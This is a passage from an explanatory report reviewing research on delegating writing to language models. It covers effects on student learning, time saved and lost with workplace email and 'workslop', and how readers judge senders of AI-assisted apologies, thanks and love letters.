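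The result held up when the researchers changed their methods. The main analysis excluded 241 of the 900 people, 69 of them because their supposedly unaided essays looked AI-written. That judgement was based on style, and nobody checked its accuracy. But putting those 69 back left the estimate at −0.38, and an analysis of all 900 gave −0.39.

The meaning of this result is less clear. The no-AI group had just practised writing an argument, and the adopt group mostly hadn't. But lack of practice alone should have left the adopt group near its baseline, and its score dropped by half a point. Perhaps people who had spent a quarter of an hour pasting brought the same attitude to the next task. Liu and colleagues say they measured a dip within one sitting, not a lasting loss of skill. They also chose the adopt instructions as an extreme. Few people who use a model are told not to change its text,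 although a student in a hurry may change very little.

The evidence on longer-lasting effects comes from studies that look beyond essays. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) describes a randomised study by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates with unrestricted access to ChatGPT remembered less after 45 days than students who used traditional study methods. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reviews a study by Zhu in which secondary school pupils with access to a language model handed in more assignments, wrote more and got higher assignment marks, but then did worse on a test of what they knew.

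In *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), however, people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more than people who practised alone, even though they spent less time, typed less and reported less effort. Outside forecasters had expected the tool to hinder learning. In the second of the paper's two experiments, people who only saw an AI-generated letter, which they could not edit, improved as much as those with the tool.

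So reading a good text can sometimes teach more than struggling to write one. The results may differ from those of the Chinese experiment because the raters scored different things. A cover letter follows conventions, which a person can pick up from an example. Liu and colleagues scored reasoning about a new question, and a student can't get a position on the working week from reading a model's argument about cars. This explanation is a guess, since nobody has run both tasks in one experiment. If it is right, the argument that writing is thinking applies only to texts where the writer has something to work out.

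### Experiments in which the model gave feedback

When a model only comments on a draft, the student still composes the sentences, so by this argument there should be little harm. The trials found little, but they don't show much lasting benefit either.

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which 459 tenth-grade pupils who were learning English wrote argumentative essays. Some received feedback from a language model before revising, and their revisions improved slightly more than those of pupils who received none (d = 0.19). When the pupils then wrote about a new topic, the difference was no longer statistically significant (d = 0.13). The second estimate isn't much smaller than the first, so the feedback may have had a slight lasting benefit or none.

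In a second trial, reported in *As effective as the teacher, but less motivating*, researchers randomly assigned 312 undergraduates in a first-year academic writing course to feedback from AI, feedback from a teacher or no substantive feedback. The AI feedback matched the teacher's for writing performance but left students less motivated than the teacher's did. The standard for calling the two equivalent was fairly loose, with a margin of 0.35 standard deviations, which is larger than the average benefit of writing to learn. Motivation may matter more than a small difference in one revision, because a student who stops caring about writing will do less of it.

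### What students ask ChatGPT for

Students don't divide neatly into those who have ChatGPT write their essay and those who ask it for comments. In *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays*, Jelson, Manesh and colleagues (2026) asked 77 college students to write an argumentative essay on a website with ChatGPT built in, and recorded every request, keystroke, copy and paste. They sorted the requests using Flower and Hayes's model of writing, which distinguishes planning a text, putting ideas into words and reviewing the result. (Flower and Hayes call the second activity "translating", even when only one language is involved.) The researchers added a category for requests for a whole essay, such as "Write an essay in response to the following prompt."

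The students fell into six groups according to whether they used ChatGPT as a source of ideas, an editor, a ghostwriter or some mixture of these. Some did what the researchers call "vibe writing", composing the essay by telling ChatGPT what to produce until they liked the output. The task required students to use ChatGPT, so the study can't show how many would choose to work this way at home.

The argument that writing is thinking doesn't account well for students who ask ChatGPT to plan their essays. Suppose one student asks ChatGPT which side to take on a question and for three reasons to support it, then writes every sentence alone. Another works out a position over lunch with a friend and has ChatGPT write it up. The second student may well have done more of the thinking, despite writing none of the prose. A rule that students must write their own sentences would allow what the first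 student did, though Jelson and colleagues warn that letting a model choose a side can deprive students of the chance to weigh opposing views.

Students may feel that an essay is their own even when they have delegated some of the thinking. Those who used ChatGPT for planning or reviewing reported a comparable sense of ownership over their essays, which the researchers think may worry teachers. Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, found that limits on access may affect this feeling. They gave 24 students no access to a model, three short answers from it or unlimited access. Essay quality was about the same in all three groups, and the students with unlimited access spent longer writing. Of the students with limited access, 62.5% would have submitted the essay as independent work, compared with 25% of those with unlimited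 access. Each group had only about eight students, so this is a difference of roughly five students against two, which could easily be due to chance.

### Does a meeting reminder involve any thought?

The sender of a reminder such as "Budget meeting, Tuesday at 3, room 204" knows all of this before typing it. The first premise fails here because writing the reminder produces no new thought. Having a model write it saves the sender a few seconds without any loss of understanding.

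Graham's own remarks support this. He observes that eminent professors who plagiarise tend to steal "the most mundane boilerplate", which a halfway decent writer could produce without effort. He takes this as a sign that the professors can't write. But if boilerplate takes no effort, a writer who delegates it can't lose much thinking.

His comparison with physical strength gives a better reason to keep writing reminders, since ordinary work once kept people strong. But the comparison holds only if writing reminders exercises the same ability as writing arguments. That seems doubtful, because writing hundreds of reminders mostly makes someone better at writing reminders. The experiments above don't settle the question, since they used essays, study material and cover letters, not reminders.

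Some texts look routine but require thought. Someone writing a meeting reminder might try to add a line on what people should bring, and realise that nobody has decided what the meeting is for. A model asked for a friendly reminder might write "so we can align on next steps", and the sender might not notice that anything was missing. If the sender could give the same information by filling in a form, they can probably delegate the writing safely.

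### Directing and checking a draft

Defenders of delegated writing usually reject the third premise, and argue that telling a model what to write and judging the result is thinking too. *In defense of AI writing*, published by the media company Every, describes how Mike Taylor, who runs its technology consulting, writes his posts. He tests a product or method, dictates how he set up the test and what happened, and has a model turn this into an article, which he then reads and revises. This takes two hours instead of a day. Taylor says he would never have a model write about a test he hadn't run.

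Taylor's method seems to keep most of the thinking but doesn't refute the argument, because he uses the model more as a translator than as a writer. Someone who explains an experiment aloud from start to finish has already had to put it into words. The harder case is a student who types one line and then checks what comes back.

Liu and colleagues offer some support for the defenders, because the people who questioned and rewrote the model's points did no worse afterwards. But those people had also written a position and an outline before seeing anything from the model, so the results can't show whether checking alone would have been enough. *When disclosure rules are not enough* describes an experiment on creative problem-solving with the same limitation. Free use of ChatGPT helped people while they had it, but the advantage disappeared when they worked alone. The people who did best on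 the later task had followed a "think first, ChatGPT later" procedure, in which they came up with their own ideas before using the model to develop and evaluate them.

*Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) concludes that students' conversations with a model can seem richer and more self-aware without leading to better learning. Two expert raters, who did not know which condition each essay came from, scored essays that students had written before and after learning about technical subjects.

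No experiment has yet compared students who write an essay with students who carefully check and correct a model's essay, giving both groups equal time and no outline first, then testing everyone unaided a few weeks later. Until someone runs one, the safest way for students to delegate writing is to work out a position before opening the model. Teachers can check whether students did so by combining the two sides' proposals, as Pedro suggests, and following the written work with questions that students couldn't prepare for. A student who understands a ghostwritten essay well enough to answer them has done some thinking, though writing the essay might have led to more.

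## Workplace email and reports: who saves time and who spends it

Most office writing is more like a meeting reminder than a student essay. The sender already knows what to say, the reader mainly wants to know what to do about it, and both want it to be short. If anyone loses when a model turns one line of instructions into an acceptable email, it is most likely the reader. Experiments show fairly clearly that people who use these tools save time. The evidence that their colleagues lose some time as a result is weaker and comes mostly from surveys.

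### Why office text is a good candidate for delegation

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tracked 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Before any of them received an AI tool, they spent an average of 11.7 hours a week on email, more than a quarter of a typical working week, although for most of them email only supported their main work. They opened about 157 emails a week and replied to about 14 conversations, so most of what they opened probably needed no answer.

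Routine workplace writing rarely has to do more than inform. Few readers care about the style of an announcement about a broken printer, and the sender is unlikely to miss writing it. Someone working in a second language may save more time with a language model than a native speaker would, and worry less about mistakes.

What people write at work without AI is often poor, too. Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues (2026) surveyed Microsoft staff for *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?*, and one employee wrote that AI had taken everyone's technical designs "from babblespeak with poor grammar to babblespeak with better grammar".

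### How much time the tools save

The best-known early measurement comes from Noy and Zhang's 2023 paper, *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. People with ChatGPT took 40% less time. The quality of their work was about 0.4 standard deviations higher, which would put the average ChatGPT user ahead of roughly two-thirds of the people without it. But each task was self-contained, and no colleague had to act on the results.

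Dillon and colleagues instead studied people doing their ordinary jobs. Between September 2023 and October 2024, the participating firms gave about half of the workers in the study, chosen at random, a licence for Microsoft 365 Copilot, a set of AI tools inside Outlook, Word and Teams. Copilot can summarise email threads, flag messages that need a reply and draft emails. The researchers followed each firm's workers for up to six months. Workers with a licence spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, and those who used Copilot in at least half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours.

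*Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same experiment, gives much smaller time savings. It covers 56 of the firms, but the main difference is how it counts email time.

| | Earlier report: time spent reading emails | Later paper: time in email "sessions" |
|---|---|---|
| Average per week without Copilot | 2.8 hours | 11.7 hours |
| Saving with a licence | 12 minutes (7%) | 1.3 hours (11%) |
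| Saving for regular users | 31 minutes (18%) | 3.6 hours (31%) |

A session is a stretch in which the worker never goes 15 minutes without opening an email. Suppose someone opens emails at 9:00, 9:10 and 9:20 and reads each for a minute. This counts as one session of 21 minutes. If a Copilot summary makes the 9:10 email unnecessary, the gap between the other two exceeds 15 minutes, and the same period counts as two sessions of one minute each. Skipping a one-minute email has taken 19 minutes off the total. Some of those 19 minutes may have gone on writing replies and some on other work, so the true saving on email probably lies somewhere between the two measures. (A third figure also circulates. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) cites a saving of about two hours a week from what appears to be the same experiment.)

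Another reason the 3.6 hours may be too high is that the researchers attributed the whole effect of the licences to regular users. If occasional Copilot users also saved some time, regular users saved less than estimated.

Neither measure shows how long people spent drafting. The clearest changes were in reading. Regular users opened about 21 fewer emails a week but replied to about as many conversations as before. The most impressive figure for time saved on email may therefore come more from summaries than from delegated writing. For longer documents, the earlier report showed that regular users finished Word files 12% sooner. In the later paper, the difference was about 5% and not statistically significant, although documents with several contributors were finished 25% sooner.

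The experiment has other limits. Microsoft was studying its own product, and the researchers never saw what anyone wrote. The models were much weaker than today's, so current savings could be larger. The most important limit for the question of who saves time and who spends it is that the typical participant had only one close colleague with a Copilot licence, so we can infer little from the results about an office in which everyone sends generated text to everyone else.

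In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) used a representative survey of Korean workers to estimate that generative AI cut working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. The time people saved had almost no correlation with changes in their output, because they mostly took it as leisure on the job. This benefits employees, though probably not in the way their employers intended. The survey covered all uses of AI at work, not just writing.

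*Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment with customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba, has some evidence about the people who receive AI-assisted messages. Agents with AI help worked faster and received better ratings from customers. But the help did not reduce how often customers had to try again, which was the study's objective measure of quality.

### What readers say they lose

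In September 2025, researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab introduced the term "workslop" for AI-generated content that burdens its readers. Harvard Business Review's *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (2025) defines it as content that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The researchers surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online. According to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025), respondents saw a definition but not the word.

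Forty percent said they had received workslop in the past month. People who had encountered it estimated that it made up 15.4% of the content they received at work, and that each instance took an average of one hour and 56 minutes to deal with. It came mostly from colleagues at the same level, but managers also sent it to their teams and received it from them. The researchers used these estimates and the respondents' salaries to estimate the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company of 10,000 people, with 41% affected, that comes to just over $9 million a year.

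These numbers can't all be true of ordinary email. The workers in Dillon and colleagues' study opened about 157 emails a week. If 15.4% of those were workslop and each took almost two hours to deal with, they would take about 47 hours a week. Respondents were presumably recalling the worst cases when they estimated the time. One manager remembered an email so unclear that it took an hour or two to gather everybody and go over the information again.

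Self-reports are also limited because recipients often can't know whether a model or a colleague wrote a bad report, and some may blame AI for ordinary carelessness. The researchers acknowledge that sloppy work has always existed, but the article has no figure for the time people lose to sloppy work written by hand. Without one, we can't tell how much AI has added to the lost time.

BetterUp also has a product to sell, leadership coaching. Its infographic about the survey recommends clearer expectations and better review, then adds, "That's what BetterUp is built for." A follow-up article, *Why People Create AI “Workslop”—and How to Stop It* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), calls workslop a management failure. Robichaux is BetterUp's chief executive. The article may be right about management, but a company that coaches managers benefits when a survey finds a large problem and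 bad management is blamed for it.

In the same survey, 53 percent of respondents admitted that at least some of the AI-generated work they sent to colleagues was unhelpful, low effort or low quality. One in ten said this was true of half or more of it. These admissions are harder to dismiss because respondents had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

Choudhuri and colleagues cite later figures, in which 38% of US desk workers reported receiving workslop and estimated that they lost 3.4 hours a month to it. That averages about 1.3 hours a month across all desk workers. A Copilot licence saved about 5.6 hours a month by the session measure, but less than an hour by the reading measure. Even if all these figures are accurate, it is unclear whether offices gain or lose time overall. The comparison is also rough, because workslop includes slides and code as well as email.

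Choudhuri and colleagues' own survey is more informative about what readers object to. They asked Microsoft employees to describe good and bad practice when a colleague uses AI on work that reaches them. 63.6% said that the sender should read and check the work first, and 18.9% complained that senders had shifted work onto the reader. People answered in their own words, so more might have agreed with each point if asked directly. A few objected specifically to the label "AI-generated, please verify", and one wrote that colleagues who use it are "subcontracting the work to ME!"

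Bad reports may do more harm than bad emails because people keep reports and build on them. The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI ‘workslop’ is rotting companies from the inside* describes Holweg and Davenport's argument that errors and low-effort work accumulate over months until employees stop trusting internal documents. If so, surveys of the people who first receive a bad report will miss part of the damage.

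### Saving ten minutes and losing sixteen

Suppose Omar has to tell eight colleagues that a supplier will deliver late. Writing the email himself would take 12 minutes, but with a model it takes two. The model's version is friendly and correct, but it is five paragraphs long and gives the new date in the fourth. Each colleague needs two extra minutes to find out what has changed. Omar saves 10 minutes and his colleagues lose 16, so together they are six minutes worse off.

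If the sender saves *s* minutes and each of *n* readers loses *t* minutes, the group saves *s* − *nt* minutes. Omar saves ten minutes, so with eight readers the group saves nothing if each reader loses 75 seconds. On a mailing list of 40 people, the same happens if each reader loses 15 seconds.

Omar is unlikely to notice. He sees the ten minutes he saves, but each colleague loses only two, which is too little to complain about.

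The same model could also have saved everyone time:

| What Omar does | Omar | Eight readers | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the model's five paragraphs | saves 10 min | lose 16 min | lose 6 min |
| Spends 3 minutes cutting them to the length of his usual email | saves 7 min | no change | save 7 min |
| Writes his usual email, then spends 1 minute having the model shorten it | loses 1 min | save 8 min | save 7 min |

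In the last row, the model is an editor, and the sender spends a little time to save the readers more. An employee who wants to look efficient has less reason to use the model this way.

Mistakes can matter more than length. If an unchecked draft causes one problem that takes an hour and 56 minutes to sort out, it cancels the time saved on almost 12 emails like Omar's. Checking also takes the least time before the email goes out, when one person who knows the facts can do it once, rather than afterwards, when eight people who don't know them may each have to do it.

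### When a manager's email comes from a model

Readers also form an opinion of the sender. For *Professionalism and Trustworthiness in AI-Assisted Workplace Writing* (2025), Peter Cardon and Anthony Coman asked about 1,100 professionals what they thought of a congratulatory message written with varying amounts of AI help, and of the person who wrote it. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, 83% thought supervisors who used little AI help were sincere, compared with between 40% and 52% for supervisors who used a lot.

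Participants generally found the AI-assisted messages polished and professional, but could still think less of the manager who sent them. PsyPost reports that some also doubted the manager's competence because they expected a manager to be able to write a simple email. Participants tended to be more forgiving of their own use of AI than of their boss's.

In the University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?*, Coman concludes that managers risk their trustworthiness when they use more than a little AI for "routine communication tasks". The experiment supports this conclusion only for messages that need to be sincere. A congratulatory message is supposed to show that the manager noticed and was pleased, and heavy AI help makes it weaker evidence of either. A notice that a meeting has changed rooms doesn't need to be sincere. Employees might still think less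 of a manager who can't write one unaided, but the sincerity figures don't measure that.

Another study by Cardon and Coman suggests that the penalty depends on readers knowing that AI wrote the message. They had ChatGPT and Google's Help Me Write each write a correction, a congratulation and an apology. According to the University of Florida, professionals who didn't know about the AI saw all the messages as positive. Those who did know found every ChatGPT message, and one of Google's, less sincere and caring.

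Employees sometimes work out that their manager used a language model, even when the manager doesn't tell them. Niederhoffer and colleagues describe someone at a technology company whose performance review didn't sound like their manager and repeated parts of their own self-evaluation. The employee felt "unvalued and unappreciated" and gave up hope of promotion. A manager with 12 reviews to write may see them as paperwork, but each employee is likely to read their own very closely.

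### Sending the prompt instead

Some readers would rather see the prompt than the text generated from it. *Just Posting Some Prompts*, an essay by Arjun Panickssery, quotes two arguments for sharing prompts. Jacob Falkovich argues that models write well enough once a person has told them exactly what to say, to whom and why, but that by then the person has already written the message, so "why let Claude be the only one who hears what you wanted to say?" Byrne Hobart wants the prompt so that ChatGPT can write him a version suited to his own interests.

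Falkovich's argument works well for much office email. Someone might give a model the prompt "tell the team the budget meeting is now Wednesday at 3, same room, bring Q3 figures". If the model has no other information about the meeting, anything it adds is either padding or a guess. The prompt is shorter than the email, and every word in it comes from someone who knows the details. Expanding it is even more pointless if the recipients have their own assistants summarise the email, since at best they get the prompt back.

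The same reasoning applies when someone answers a colleague's question by pasting in a model's reply. The colleague wrote the prompt and could have given it to the model directly. One respondent quoted by Choudhuri and colleagues asks co-workers to "assume I've already asked the AI".

Other prompts would be almost useless to the reader. "Summarise the attached complaints for the board" is no help without the complaints, which may run to 300 pages or contain names the board shouldn't see. Panickssery makes a similar point by posting some of his real prompts. One asks for a profile of everyone who matters in a debate and a classification of their views. A reader given only this prompt would know what Panickssery wanted to find out but have none of the findings.

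A prompt can also be complete but unsuitable for its reader. It might be in Spanish, or be a ten-minute dictation that takes longer to read than the finished page. It might include an instruction like "be polite, he's already furious about the invoice". Sometimes no single prompt exists, because the sender reached the final text through a dozen rounds of corrections.

Hobart's version has another problem in an office, where people often need to refer to the same document. If eight colleagues each generate their own report from the same prompt, they get eight different ones, and a sentence one of them quotes in a meeting may not appear in anyone else's. Each of them would also have to check their own copy.

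For reports, Choudhuri and colleagues suggest attaching a short summary that names the person responsible for the work and explains what AI contributed, what someone has checked and what is still uncertain. They haven't tested this. Such a summary would be excessive for a three-line email, where the sender can compare the model's version with the prompt and delete whatever the model added.

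## Apologies, thanks and love letters: how readers judge the sender

On 13 February 2023, a gunman killed three students and wounded five at Michigan State University. Three days later, the diversity office of Peabody College at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee emailed its students about the shooting. According to BuzzFeed News' *Vanderbilt University Staff Apologized For Using AI To Write An Email*, the 297-word message ended by citing ChatGPT in the form academics use for a private letter: "Paraphrase from OpenAI's ChatGPT AI language model, personal communication, February 15, 2023."

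Vanderbilt's Peabody EDI Office used ChatGPT to write an email about the Michigan State shooting. An associate dean apologised the next day for "poor judgment", as Perrotta reported in the student newspaper article *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT*. Two associate deans then stepped back from their duties during a university review, according to BestColleges' *Vanderbilt Apologizes For ChatGPT-Generated Email About Michigan State Shooting*. HuffPost quotes a student whose sister attended Michigan State and who thought the office had used a computer "because you can't be bothered to reflect on it yourself".

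In its apology, Vanderbilt stood by what the email had said about inclusivity and regretted only the use of ChatGPT. But the email's wording may have been part of the problem. Its first sentence moved from the shootings to "creating inclusive environments", and CBS News' *Vanderbilt apologizes for ChatGPT-generated letter on Michigan State shooting* reported that many people found the email impersonal. An administrator could have written the same thing unaided, and students might have disliked it just as much. Researchers can separate reactions to the wording from reactions to the use of a model by showing people the same message with and without a disclosure label, a notice that a model helped to write it.

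### The tasks that readers judge most harshly

The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) with 3,935 British participants. The researchers preregistered all six, recording their plans before collecting data. Participants judged people who used AI for tasks ranging from writing code and planning a day to composing wedding vows. They judged people most harshly for using it to write love letters, apologies and wedding vows.

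The researchers also found that people who used AI for personal messages seemed less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier, even when they finished the task themselves, had good reasons for using AI and were honest about it. High-quality writing didn't prevent these judgments either, according to Collins in *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*.

In *Using AI for apologies could cause ‘Canadian Sorry’ to lose its soul*, Gonzales describes the studies' most favourable case, in which the sender took only ideas and feedback from the AI, copied none of its text and was completely open about this. Participants still rated the sender of a love letter, vow or apology as less moral, less warm and less authentic than someone who had used no AI. For code or a dinner recipe, the same use of AI did not lower ratings of the person's morality or warmth, although participants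 still thought the person had made less effort.

In these comparisons, senders who admitted using AI were still judged less favorably than people who wrote unaided, but this doesn't mean that admitting it is no better than hiding it and getting caught.

Claessens and colleagues think that effort matters mainly for what it suggests about the sender. Someone who takes a shortcut with an apology appears to care less about it, and the words seem less their own. Effort affects apologies in the same way when no AI is involved. Scientific American's *Why Some Apologies Feel Hollow—And Others Don't* gives the example of a student who seems sorrier if they make a special trip to another student's class to apologize than if they wait until the two next happen to meet.

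### Weaker evidence, or evidence against the sender?

An AI label makes an apology seem less warm, and there are two possible explanations. Readers may take the use of AI as a sign that the sender is cold, or they may decide that they can no longer learn much about the sender from the apology. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) argue for the second explanation in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*. It concerns the message's diagnosticity, which is how strongly the message counts as evidence about the sender's character.

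The two explanations predict the same result for an apology but different results for a reproach. If readers see using AI as a sign of coldness, a reproach labelled as AI-written should make the sender look colder than the same reproach without the label. If the label instead makes any message, kind or unkind, weaker evidence about the sender, the labelled reproach should make them look less cold.

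In the first of two studies, 119 people in the United States imagined planning a neighbourhood fair with a friend called John. The plan went down badly at a meeting, and John sent a short text that either apologised for his suggestions or blamed the participant's. For half of the participants, the text ended with "parts of this message were written with the help of AI". They then rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to communicate in this way, and how likely a cold person would be to do so. The researchers combined the two ratings into a signal-validity score:

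$$V = \frac{W}{W + C}$$

Here, *W* is the rating for a warm person and *C* is the rating for a cold one. If a reader gives an apology a 6 for warm people and a 2 for cold people, *V* is 6/(6 + 2), or 0.75, so the apology is good evidence that John is warm. If the reader thinks both kinds of people are equally likely to send it and gives each a 5, *V* is 0.5 and the apology isn't evidence either way. A reproach rated 4 for warm people and 6 for cold people has a *V* of 0.4, which points towards coldness.

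The second study added a thank-you message and a boast, and 280 people rated John's warmth directly on a scale from 1 to 7.

| John's message | *V* without label | *V* with label | Warmth without label | Warmth with label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | – | – | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Reproach | 0.39 | 0.50 | 4.08 | 4.22 |
| Boast | – | – | 4.08 | 4.31 |

The drops for apologies and thanks are large and very unlikely to be chance. The rises for reproaches and boasts are in the direction Khadpe and colleagues predicted, but none is statistically significant. They write in their abstract that AI help makes the sender of a reproach look less cold, but the data don't establish this. With about 35 people in each group, the true effect on a reproach could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 0.4 points of warmth to a gain of about 0.7. That range excludes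 a loss as large as the 1.08 points for apologies, and this difference is hard to explain if readers simply hold AI use against people.

The idea that an AI label weakens evidence about the writer can also explain why Claessens and colleagues found no loss of warmth for recipes and code. A recipe gives readers little evidence of whether its author is kind, so there is almost none for the label to weaken.

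The two accounts still differ on whether a labelled apology can lower a reader's opinion of the sender. Ines had to tell her friend Dana that she couldn't help with the move. Suppose Dana already thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that Ines is a warm person. If the ratings behind *V* were real probabilities, an apology with ratings of 6 and 2 would triple the odds to 27 to 1, raising Dana's confidence from 90% to about 96%. An apology with two 5s would leave the odds at 9 to 1. On this account, a labelled apology may not improve Dana's opinion of Ines, but it can't lower it. If delegating an apology shows that Ines doesn't care, as Claessens and colleagues suggest, then a labelled apology can make Dana think less of her.

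Khadpe and colleagues didn't include a group who read about the fair but received no message from John, so we can't tell whether a labelled apology is worse than silence. They did ask the people who saw a label why John had used AI. Of the 145 reasons the researchers counted, 73 were that he needed help finding the words, and only nine were that he lacked regard for the other person, which fits their account. But the label also lowered ratings of John's competence, from 4.70 to 4.09 on average across the four messages. People also expect less of a casual text about a fair than of a wedding vow, so readers may be less forgiving of AI use in vows.

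### Guilt on the sender's side

Senders can also feel bad about delegating a message, even if nobody finds out. *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* (Givi, Kirk and Hass, 2026) describes five experiments in which hundreds of people imagined using AI to write messages to someone they loved, such as birthday cards, love letters and notes of appreciation. In every case, people felt guiltier than if they had written the message themselves.

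The researchers attribute the guilt to a "source-credit discrepancy", the gap between who wrote a message and who appears to have written it. To test this, they compared using AI with buying a card with a printed message and having a friend secretly write the message. People felt no guilt about the card, because everyone knows the buyer didn't write it, but they felt as guilty about using a friend's words as about using AI. Guilt was weaker when the message never reached the recipient, and when the recipient was an acquaintance instead of someone close.

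If the guilt comes from taking undeserved credit, admitting the use of AI should relieve it, but readers then think less of the sender. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins report an experiment with 547 people, who thought it important for writers to disclose their use of AI yet trusted a text less when they learned of it. This gives writers a reason to say nothing. The experiment used a work email and a social media post about remote work, so it isn't direct evidence about love letters. For apologies, Sahebi and colleagues cite earlier work by Glikson and Asscher, who found that people were less willing to forgive the sender when AI had helped.

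Givi and colleagues recommend using AI to brainstorm and then making the final message one's own. This may make senders feel less guilty, but it would not fully satisfy the British participants, who still gave lower ratings to people who did almost exactly this and admitted it.

### Suggested sentences or questions for a thank-you letter

A model can help with a personal message without supplying any of its sentences. Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, compared this kind of help with ready-made wording. They asked 401 people to spend at least 15 minutes writing either a letter of thanks to a particular person or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. Psychologists use both exercises to improve well-being. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two kinds of help from GPT-4o:

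- In *co-writing*, the model suggested how to continue whenever the writer paused for about a second. After "Dear Baba, I just wanted to start off by saying", it offered "thank you for always being there for me."
- In *scaffolding*, the model asked a question after 20 seconds without typing, such as how a friendship had affected the writer's enjoyment of a hobby. It added nothing to the text.

People in all the groups reported more gratitude and greater satisfaction with their lives afterwards. Co-writing improved the balance of positive over negative feelings by 0.8 to 1.6 points, on a scale that normally runs from −24 to 24, while scaffolding left the balance unchanged or slightly worse. People also found co-writing easier to use. These results count slightly against the idea that emotional writing suffers when a model supplies the words, though the difference in mood is small.

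When people used a slider to divide ownership of the text between themselves and the AI, those with scaffolding claimed a larger share, but a separate set of questions about ownership showed no significant difference. Among the co-writers, those who accepted more suggestions felt that less of the text was theirs (a correlation of −0.43), and there was no sign that their well-being improved more.

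The kind of help, co-writing or scaffolding, made no measurable difference to how much people revealed about themselves. Another language model scored each text from 1 to 3 for personal feelings, thoughts and information. Average scores for feelings were 2.77 with co-writing and 2.73 with scaffolding, and the other two averages were the same to two decimal places. The exercise did make a difference, with more feelings in letters and more thoughts in private reflections.

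This null result is weaker than it looks, because the average scores were so close to the maximum of 3 that there was little room for a difference to show. The co-writers also accepted few suggestions, about 12% in letters and 18% in reflections, so they probably wrote most of the text themselves. One said that the suggestions mainly got them thinking again when they were stuck.

The study had no group that wrote without AI, so the improvements may have come entirely from the exercise rather than the model. Technical problems also put scaffolding at a disadvantage, since 16% of that group said the assistant was offline, showed errors or never appeared, compared with 11% of co-writers. Even so, 12% of people with scaffolding said it made them think more deeply, compared with 2% of co-writers. One co-writer found the suggested text "more fake and inauthentic" and felt the letter had to be in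 their own words. The researchers didn't ask any recipients whether they would have noticed a difference.

### People who have the feeling but not the words

Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, collected 131 public posts, videos and articles about using AI to communicate with a romantic partner. The most common explanation was that the feeling already existed and the model only helped to express it. One person, for example, knew they were sorry, but everything they wrote sounded defensive. Wang and Luppi call putting a feeling into words "articulation labor" and distinguish it from the work of having the feeling, which nobody can do for someone else.

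On this view, the model is a translator. Blockchain Research Lab's *New Research on the Societal Impact of Large Language Models* reports a similar defence from interviews that Lennart Ante conducted with 45 users of dating apps. Of these, 23 had used AI to write their messages, and most of them thought it made them sound more like themselves. One described herself as "great in person but terrible at texting". Another, who was not a native English speaker, wanted matches to judge her personality and not her phrasing. (It also had a cost. Some dreaded the first date, where they would have to be as witty as their messages.)

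The defence works best when the sender already has something to say. One person in Wang and Luppi's collection couldn't tell whether they were angry or just hurt until prompted by a question from ChatGPT. That may be useful, but the model's wording could then shape the feeling it is supposed to express. Other people used the model to interpret their partner's messages before it suggested a reply, which goes well beyond translation.

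The guilt experiments suggest why using AI is unlike choosing a nice greeting card, a comparison one person made because what counts is the thought. Senders usually present a generated apology as their own words, which they don't do with a card's printed verse.

People most often explained John's use of AI by saying he may have needed help, but they still rated his apology as less warm. This may be fair. A model can produce the same fluent apology for someone who is sorry and for someone who just wants the argument to end, so readers can't use fluency to tell them apart. People who struggle with words lose the most, because they can't easily prove they are sincere.

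Details may help. Dana might prefer Ines's rough draft because it mentioned the hospital and the van, which a model working from a one-line prompt could not have known about. Khadpe and colleagues suggest that writing tools could show the recipient how long the sender spent or how hard they searched for the right words. They haven't tested this, and people could presumably learn to fake these signs of effort too.

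The problem mostly disappears when both people know about the model and want its help. Wang and Luppi describe a couple who kept arguing about chores and together asked ChatGPT, out loud, to translate each partner's position for the other. Because they did this together, neither could mistake the model's words for their partner's.

### When the reader doesn't know

In most of these experiments, researchers ask participants to judge an imagined sender and tell them that AI was involved. In real life, the message comes from someone the recipient knows, who often doesn't mention AI.

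Senders seem to get full credit as long as readers don't suspect that AI was involved. GPT-4 wrote all of John's messages, including the unlabelled apology that earned him 5.83 out of 7 for warmth. In the workplace studies of managers' emails, people who didn't know about the AI also responded well to the messages.

Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, came closer to testing what happens when a reader finds out that AI was involved. They had 261 people in Japan read texts, all written by GPT-4o, and rate the author. They then told the readers that AI had written or edited some percentage of each text, from 0% to 100%, and asked them to rate the author again. Ratings fell further as the stated percentage rose.

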